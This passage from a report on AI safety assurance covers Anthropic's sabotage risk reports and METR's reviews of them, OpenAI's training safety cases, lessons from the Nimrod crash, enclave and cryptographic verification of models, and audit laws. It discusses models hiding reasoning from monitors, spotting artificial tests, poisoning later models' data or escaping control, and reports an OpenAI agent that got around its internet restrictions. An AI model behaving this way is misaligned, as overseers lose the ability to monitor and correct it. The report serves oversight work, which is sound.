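*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these arguments. It concludes that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy, and published it in October 2025 with one review by an internal team and one by METR.

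The report covers nine ways a model could help bring about a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models or escaping the company's control. It gives reasons why each is unlikely and makes three claims that apply to all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. The claim about hidden reasoning also supports the safeguards, because monitors that read a model's reasoning are of little use if the model can leave its plans out.

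For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed the company's autonomy threshold. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to rely on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. For example, it asked whether training had penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Such training might teach a model to conceal its intentions instead of giving them up.

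Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The reviewers exposed this error without testing the model. They had less success checking other answers. They wanted to compare the checklist with what employees believed, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but they had interviewed only one employee by the time they finished. They also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates supported the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable.

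METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic had been too confident about hidden reasoning, because Opus 4 could have learned in training to act on bad motives almost by instinct, without writing them down. The reviewers considered this unlikely and did not think a model this limited could do much damage that way. An earlier draft of the review had raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version raised three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

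In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the case for a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again called the risk very low but not negligible. The reviewers again agreed, but had more doubts about the reasoning:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agree | Such goals could come from stages of training that the argument neglected |
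| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Minor points only |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | The model may recognise artificial tests |
| Its limited abilities, together with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Agree | Nobody had directly measured its hidden reasoning with full elicitation |

METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence on the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three initially called this likely and two said it was already possible, but all five changed their minds after someone followed up with them, so the final count was zero. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them and recommended a more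 rigorous test.

Anthropic settled some of the reviewers' other questions in private correspondence, which also raised new ones. It told them that an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. The reviewers became slightly less worried about the model, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments contained mistakes nobody had caught.

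The reviewers acknowledged that they would have been less confident in their conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A safety case written before release could not have included that evidence. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review. It did not, but readers would never have seen a review that it blocked. METR wants to replace the veto with a narrower right to redact sensitive information.

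Anthropic has since extended its reports to more types of risk. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report and the sections on misalignment and automated research in the August report. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is reported. This is some evidence that the company will publish a less favourable conclusion when the facts change, although it has not yet shown what it would do if a safety argument failed.

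### OpenAI's plan for safety cases during training

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. A safety case written for a product launch would have come too late to prevent the incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

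The guidelines cover how to train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. For example, developers would set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

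Several senior leaders, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, leaders responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

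The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the plan but doubted that all these measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted board members and technical staff to have vetoes too, and he wanted the company to treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Otherwise, a company with good safeguards could have a clean record while its models kept trying to get past them.

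OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to customers. The reviewers it names are internal bodies, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. They may well be demanding, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

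### Reviewing a case and building one

Someone who reviews a developer's case starts with the developer's choice of dangers, tests and evidence. This saves time and uses the developer's knowledge, but the reviewer can easily overlook a danger the developer left out, because there is no faulty claim to object to. Good reviewers can still find omissions. In the Opus 4.6 case, METR noticed that part of Anthropic's argument relied on an unstated assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

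An assessor who builds an independent case decides which dangers matter before looking at the developer's answer, then gathers evidence on each. This takes more people and deeper access, and the assessor may miss problems that only the developer's engineers would think of. But if the assessor's case and the developer's case reach the same conclusion by different routes, they are less likely to share a mistake. METR tried its own assessment across several companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

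Apollo Research's work at OpenAI falls somewhere between the two. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that a team of six will spend four months assessing four claims. One is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, and another is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Like a reviewer, Apollo will have a fixed list of claims, but it will also have the models, data and computing power to run its own tests. OpenAI says the work complements its safety cases.

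### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod crash

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who write a safety case to prove that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and interpret ambiguous evidence in their favour. Designers already have every reason to believe that their system works, so she would have safety engineers look for ways it could fail.

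The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably come into contact with a hot air duct. The design had been dangerous for decades. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case, completed the year before the crash, that should have revealed this.

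BAE Systems, which did most of the work on that safety case, left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years. He said this assumption had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

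Some of the reasoning about Claude has similar weaknesses. METR describes follow-up with the five people who gave worrying answers to the staff survey, but none with the other 11. If Anthropic questioned only the unwelcome answers, the survey was likely to be biased towards the conclusion the company wanted. METR also relied on a few weeks without a major incident, although a rare failure can stay hidden for much longer. This resembles the argument from the Nimrod's flying record, though METR stated openly that those weeks affected its confidence.

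Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them short, easy to understand and "home-grown", which supports the idea that the people who know a system best should write them. Defenders of safety cases also reply to Leveson that somebody other than the author must attack the argument. The Nimrod case shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough. METR did far more than QinetiQ, and Anthropic changed its reports as a result, but METR accepted the company's overall conclusion in both reviews. Two reviews are too few to tell whether this is because the conclusions were correct or because reviewers who depend on a developer's evidence rarely find enough to overturn them.

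Another remedy is to record doubts in the safety case. OpenAI's guidelines call for written dissents, including exercises in which staff imagine that a training run has gone wrong and work out why. METR asked Anthropic to identify which evidence would change Anthropic's conclusion if it turned out differently. But BAE Systems also recorded open hazards for the Nimrod aircraft, which kept flying anyway. Recording doubts protects people only if an unresolved doubt can stop the project, or if a named person has to accept the risk.

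Authors can also state their confidence as a number. "Very low but not negligible" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million, so two people who agree on the words may disagree about the risk. A number would expose that disagreement, although it would still be largely a matter of judgement because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Predictions about what a model can do are easier to check, and METR wanted more of them in the Opus 4.6 report. If Anthropic predicted that the model could not complete a particular ten-hour task, for example, an outsider could test the prediction by giving the model that task.

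## The case for technical proof by hardware attestation and cryptography

METR could not check everything that Anthropic told it about Claude, and readers of METR's reviews cannot check what METR saw. Supporters of technical proof want outsiders to depend less on anyone's word. They would use cryptography (mathematical methods for keeping data secret and detecting changes to it) and chips that sign a record of what they run. A customer or regulator could then verify a result even if they suspected both the developer and the auditor of lying.

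Distrust also hinders honest audits, because each side has secrets to protect from the other. An auditor who sends test questions through the developer's ordinary service reveals them to the developer. The developer can promise not to keep logs, but the auditor cannot confirm that it kept the promise. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that a test could stay secret.

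Rival developers have even less reason to trust each other. In May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held AViD, a workshop on these methods for more than 100 researchers and engineers. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), notes that OpenAI has discussed a coordinated slowdown at critical moments, and that leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would prefer to slow down collectively. Each company would want evidence that the others had slowed down too, and might not accept it from an auditor a competitor had hired.

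### Committing to a model before the test

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash or find a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its weights before a test without revealing the weights. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the developer cannot later swap in another model without changing the hash.

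The auditor should commit to the test in the same way. Otherwise, a dishonest auditor could change the questions after seeing the answers.

A published hash proves very little until someone computes the hash of the model that is running, which outsiders normally can't do. Even then, a mismatch doesn't show how much the model has changed. Compressing a model so that it needs less computing power changes its hash, even if the model behaves almost identically, and so does secretly retraining it to carry out cyberattacks. The hash of the weights stays the same if the company removes a safety filter or rewrites the model's hidden instructions, so a commitment meant to cover the whole product has to include these parts as well.

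### How an enclave proves what it is running

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. An outsider can check what software is inside it. Trask and colleagues describe the process, which works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
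2. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the first layer of software before running it. Each layer then hashes the next, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that will run the test. This is known as measured start-up.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt data, but only this enclave can decrypt it.
4. The chip signs a report that contains all the hashes, the public key, and a random number that the verifier has just chosen.
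5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, uses the random number to rule out an old report, and compares the hashes with the values it expects. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts its data and sends it to the enclave.

A verifier can only know which hashes to expect if it knows which software each one stands for. Ideally, the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, so anyone can build the software and compute its hash. People without the skill to do this can rely on others who have done it. One honest person who builds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

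The signed report proves to anyone with the right expected values that a genuine chip started exactly this software. It does not prove that the software is harmless, because a program that sent every test question to the developer would get an equally valid signature. Somebody therefore has to read the code. The software's designers also have to remove features such as remote login, which an administrator could use to change the program after the chip signs the report.

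The verifier still has to trust the manufacturer to protect its keys, write sound firmware, and not conspire with the computer's operator. The lowest layers of the firmware are closed, and outsiders cannot rebuild them. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of secure hardware, and current designs offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

### A secret test on secret weights

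*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for a complete audit built around an enclave. This design could check the claim "The model we sell today passed our cyber tests before release."

Suppose an auditor has 500 secret questions about hacking and a developer has a secret model. The auditor agrees on the questions and the grading program with a regulator. An enclave then starts from public software and publishes its signed report. The auditor and the developer each check the report and send their files in encrypted form. The enclave decrypts the files, hashes them, and runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where neither side's code can tamper with the measurements. It releases a single overall result, such as 40 correct answers out of 500. A signed statement links this result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the grading program.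 The enclave publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.

The auditor can accept the score because it belongs to the committed model and nobody at the developer saw the questions. The developer can accept it too, because the auditor could not change the questions midway or copy the weights. But since the developer never sees the test, it has to rely on the regulator to judge whether the questions are reasonable.

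To support the claim that the audited model is "the model we sell today", the developer would also have to serve customers from an enclave. The enclave would fetch the audit record from the public log and stop if the model's hash did not match the one in the record. Each reply would come with a signature linking it to the audited model and its score. A customer who received dangerous instructions from a model with a good score could give the signed reply to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

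Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, and ran 500 prompts from each of three existing benchmarks. Their Amazon enclave used ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models, and they had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight to save memory.

| Set-up | Version of the model | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
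|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | Compressed | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Compressed | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | Uncompressed | 202 | $0.12 |

The audit cost about 48 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as normal use of the model on a GPU. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from running without a GPU. Generating 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take just over three days in the enclave, compared with about 40 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave with a suitable GPU could cut the overhead to about five times.

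Compression also lowered the model's performance. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% and the uncompressed model scored 58.9%, although a shorter context size may explain part of the gap. The enclave can compress a model itself and sign a statement that links the hashes of the two models, but this proves only where the smaller model came from. If compression also made the model worse at hacking, an audit of the compressed model would make the full model look safer than it is.

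A cautious verifier could repeat the audit on enclaves from several manufacturers and accept the result only if it was the same on all of them. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes results harder to forge but secrets easier to steal. Suppose there are three kinds of enclave, each with an independent 5% chance of being broken. An attacker must break all three to forge the result, and the chance of that is about 1 in 8,000. Stealing the weights or the questions requires only one broken enclave, and the chance that at least one is broken is about 14%.

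### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried out a GPU enclave with staff from Anthropic and the British government's AI institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used harmless stand-ins for each side's secrets: GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, for Anthropic's private models, and five rows from a public biology dataset for the institute's confidential tests. The participants could see the model's whole design and all the code that would run.

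Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Participants asked for something simpler, like the lock icon browsers use to show that a website is secure.

The pilot showed that two organisations could run an evaluation this way, but neither had risked anything valuable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges this and describes a second pilot in 2026 that used real secrets. AVERI (the auditing institute that Brundage founded) and the Singapore AI Safety Institute each used secret prompts to test Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the second pilot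 on behalf of Google DeepMind in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

AVERI used prompts that MLCommons, an AI benchmarking organisation, had held in reserve and never run on any model. The prompts covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The model ran in Google's cloud on a single Nvidia H100, a GPU that supports enclaves. AVERI staff decrypted and graded the answers. This allowed more human judgement than a design that releases only a total score, but it also let the evaluators see more of the model's behaviour.

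Google did not want to reveal all the code that runs Gemini, and evaluators may also want to hide how they grade answers. The pilot's design therefore lets each side redact parts of its code. Software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave. An evaluator could then approve code it cannot read, knowing that the code cannot leak the questions.

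In practice, AVERI still had to trust Google. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source operations would have taken too much work, so AVERI could neither inspect all of it nor rely on the automatic check. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues disclose these shortcomings and plan to address them. The enclave probably made an accidental leak much less likely, but an evaluator who suspected Google of deliberately copying the questions would have had no proof that it hadn't.

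The pilot also produced little public evidence about how Gemini performed, though it showed that this kind of test can run on a commercial model. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of GPU enclaves at less than 5%, citing a 2023 figure from Nvidia, but do not report a measurement from the pilot. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing overhead. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) likewise argues that routine outside scrutiny will require simpler bureaucratic procedures as well as technology that works at scale. The American standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and intends to use what it learns to develop voluntary standards. Standard procedures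 could spare each new pair of organisations from negotiating everything from scratch.

Current enclaves are also typically unsuitable for training or running frontier models of several terabytes at scale, *AViD Workshop 2026* reports. The weights of a model with a trillion two-byte parameters take up about 2 terabytes, the memory of 25 chips like the one in the Gemini pilot. Google already uses enclaves in production to analyse private data, but with a model of only 4 billion parameters and without GPUs. Its slides, which USENIX published, describe speed and memory as significant challenges for models above 20 billion parameters.

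Developers have their own reasons to solve these problems. Anthropic wants to use enclaves to protect its weights from theft and its customers' data from unauthorized access. If companies build enclaves into their services for security, auditors could use the same equipment at much lower extra cost.

### Proofs that do not need a secure chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Running an AI model involves a long series of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, which a developer can express as equations. For a given prompt and answer, the developer can produce a short certificate proving that it has weights that match the published hash and satisfy the equations. A verifier needs only the hash, the prompt, the answer and the certificate. A false certificate has a negligible chance of passing if the underlying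 mathematics is sound and the equations describe the model correctly.

A cryptographic certificate proves to the verifier that an answer came from the committed model, without requiring trust in a chip manufacturer. But the developer normally has to see the prompt to produce the certificate, so the method protects the developer's weights but not the auditor's questions. An auditor with a secret test would still need an enclave or some other way to hide it.

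Zero-knowledge proofs have also been too slow for large models. Producing a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described at the workshop how his group and others have been narrowing this gap over the past two years. The workshop summary suggests that nobody can yet prove a frontier model's answers as it produces them, but that doing so is increasingly plausible in the coming years.

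An approach that takes less computation is to repeat a small part of the work. The developer records prompts and answers in a log and publishes a hash of the log. A checker then picks entries at random, runs the committed model on the same prompts and compares the answers. The developer has to publish the hash before it knows which entries the checker will pick, because otherwise it could correct only those entries.

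If a checker recomputes a random sample of 300 answers and can recognise any that came from a different model, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, when 1% of all answers were substituted. The chance falls to about 3% when only one in 10,000 was. Recomputation is therefore good at catching a company that routinely serves a different model, but poor at catching one that does so for a few selected customers.

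Checkers could examine training in a similar way. The developer would save the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used between saves. A checker would start from one saved version, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether it produced the following version. Repeating a randomly chosen 1% of the training would cost roughly 1% of the original computing bill. The checker also needs the weights, so both sides would have to agree on a secure place for the check, such as an enclave or an isolated computer.

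Honest recomputation does not always give identical answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and a tiny change can lead a model to choose a different word. Some models also send each input to a few of their many specialised parts, and that selection can vary. A checker who allows for these differences might overlook a small deliberate change. At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype meant to overcome this problem. Recomputation also depends on a complete log, because a checker can't sample a conversation the developer never recorded. Anjay Friedman of the research organisation RAND led a discussion at the same workshop on how to log a model's inputs and outputs securely and comprehensively.

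### Testing which model a public service provides

A customer without signed replies or access to the weights can still compare a company's public service with the model an auditor examined. The auditor records the audited model's answers to a set of prompts. A tester then sends the same prompts to the public service many times and checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

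Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and the model behind the public service does so 60% of the time. A tester would need about 350 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the figures were 70% and 69%, the tester would need about 33,000 from each. Using many different questions helps, because small differences can add up.

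This kind of test can give anyone with ordinary access strong evidence that two models differ, but it cannot prove that they are the same. The public model might behave differently only on prompts that the tester did not try, and the company could send the audited model's answers to accounts it recognised as testers' accounts. A difference can also have an innocent explanation, such as a new filter or a change to the model's instructions, so testers who find one should ask the company about it before making accusations.

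Signed answers would be stronger evidence. Participants at the AViD workshop paid particular attention to proving which version of a model is running, because it seems feasible with current methods and has commercial value. A company could also use such proof to detect insider tampering with its model. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype that would link each output to a specific set of weights.

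### Hidden models and compute accounting

Hardware attestation and cryptography can prove that a given test gave a given result on a given model, but not that the test was the right one or that no other model exists.

A company can also publish a genuine result that misleads people. Trask and colleagues cite research that found one leading developer had tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. Attestation could have confirmed that the score was real and belonged to that version, but readers would also have needed to know about the other 26. A public log that automatically records every official test helps, but a developer could still run tests on its own computers first.

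Compute accounting would address the question of other models more directly. Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so a company that had to explain how it used all its chips would find it harder to hide a large training run. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It can show that 40 million went to declared training runs, 25 million went to serving customers, and 5 million were idle. The remaining 2 million chip-hours, less than 3% of the total, are unexplained. This might be too little to train a new frontier model but enough to retrain an existing one for a dangerous purpose. An auditor would need to decide in advance how large a gap was acceptable.

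Each entry in the accounts also needs evidence, since a company could label a secret training run as customer service. Enclaves could sign records of what each chip did. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are exploring zero-knowledge proofs of how much computing power went into training a model. Repeating parts of a declared training run could help confirm that it was real. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, better evidence about training, including how much computing power it used, is still a direction for future research.

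Countries that do not trust each other would probably also need evidence from outside the chips. A government with full control of a data centre has the time and resources to attack the hardware inside, so signed records alone are unlikely to satisfy an adversary or meet assurance level 4. Inspectors could install sensors that measure how much power the chips draw. Training a model and answering customers' questions may produce different patterns of power use, which would let inspectors tell which kind of work the chips were doing without seeing the weights or the data. The readings are imprecise, which also makes them less likely to reveal commercial secrets. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp of MATS, an AI safety research programme, presented early work on this at the workshop.

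Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed checking the chips' memory instead. For example, a verifier could instruct a chip to fill its memory with random data and then quickly respond to queries about that data. A chip that responded correctly would have little room left for a hidden model at that moment. Such methods might not require companies to replace their existing hardware, but they cover only chips the verifier knows about. To rule out a secret model in an undeclared data centre, someone would also have to track who buys AI chips and where the chips go.

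## The case for audits required and supervised by public authorities

Developers consented to nearly all the outside checks described so far. Anthropic let METR review its risk reports and could have stopped METR from publishing. Google decided which Gemini model to open to secret tests. A company free to refuse a check has the most reason to refuse when it expects a bad result. Evidence from voluntary checks can therefore make AI systems look safer than they are, even if every published finding is accurate.

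Supporters of legal requirements want legislators to decide who must produce evidence, who checks it and what happens if the result is bad. California's legislature moved in this direction in 2025 with SB 53, a law on frontier developers. The law's findings state that reporting must be mandatory and standardised for the public to get timely and accurate information (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). An expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had reached a similar view. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025), the group found that developers do not always volunteer information about their security practices or pre-release tests, and METR reported that it had only "limited access" for an evaluation in 2024.

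### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies one way to show they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. They also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

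The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Voluntary evidence is unreliable because companies are free to refuse access, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Developers must disclose in the report how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. The law also protects whistleblowers and creates a civil penalty that the state's attorney general can enforce (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028.

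| Rule | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer | The AI Office and, under the code, usually outside evaluators | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and fines for breaking the rules |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | No compulsory outside check | Civil penalties, if the company broke the law |
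| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | A developer that chooses an audit | Auditors on a state register | The audit may count in a lawsuit |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | A state office, with no compulsory audit | Civil penalties, if the company broke the law |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed | An external auditor or evaluator | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | The developer | Licensed private verifiers | Government action if a catastrophe is imminent |

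SB 53 does not penalize a bad test result in itself. A developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, makes false statements about the risks or fails to report an incident, so a company with an undemanding framework can comply easily. The penalty is also small, at no more than $1 million per violation, which is about what Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated a single level 2 audit would cost. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

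California's SB 1047 would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026, according to LegiPlex, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2026, he signed SB 1119, which addresses a narrower risk by requiring operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports.

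The same article reports that company executives at the White House meeting that month endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation. The accord they signed on 29 September 2026 includes the pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary. A company that hired an undemanding auditor, or ignored what the auditor found, would risk little beyond its reputation.

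The FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory across the United States. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The duties it would impose grow with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the audit requirement. Opponents mainly object to a different part of the package the bill came from. That part would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters.

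Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was waiting in September for a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for one in November. Keith (2026) reports in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Democrats then won both houses of Congress and will take over the committee in January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, that states may move faster than Congress.

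### California's registered auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates anyone who sells a "covered AI audit". From 2029, these auditors must be on a state register. They may not check their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the same company within the past 12 months. Their reports must describe the audit's limits and the remedies for any failings, and they must keep their records for at least ten years. Auditors who break these rules can lose their registration, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

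California's SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors with expertise in AI risk, which the law calls independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency will decide who qualifies, and must consider each applicant's technical staff, methods and independence from the companies it assesses. Credentialed organisations must report every year on their methods and funding. An executive order moved the deadline for publishing the criteria forward to May 2027, and the agency must complete key work on the register by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

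Developers do not have to hire any of these auditors. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, states that the law does not require an audit to develop or sell AI in California.

The audits SB 813 describes may also reveal little about how dangerous an AI system is. In an earlier version of the bill, a covered audit assessed whether a system met the minimum safety or security requirements of state law, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813*. In the final version, it assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. An auditor checking the claim "The model we sell today passed our cyber tests before release" could confirm that the company had a testing procedure and followed it, without judging whether the tests were any good. A mid-2026 version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and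 a more demanding one for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators later removed the commission from the bill.

In November, four experts advising the governor recommended much stricter rules. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under their proposals, state officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. These are only recommendations, but legislators can introduce bills based on them from 7 December.

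Newsom's executive order had also raised the possibility of having third parties write the companies' safety plans, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). That would conflict with the main argument for safety cases, that the developer knows its system best. Someone else would also have to check the plans, since AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work.

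### Legal protection for audited developers

The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers certified by a licensed private body a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) called this "civil immunity", though the law firm Pillsbury noted an exception for intentional misconduct. The next version would have created only a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The final law provides only that an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

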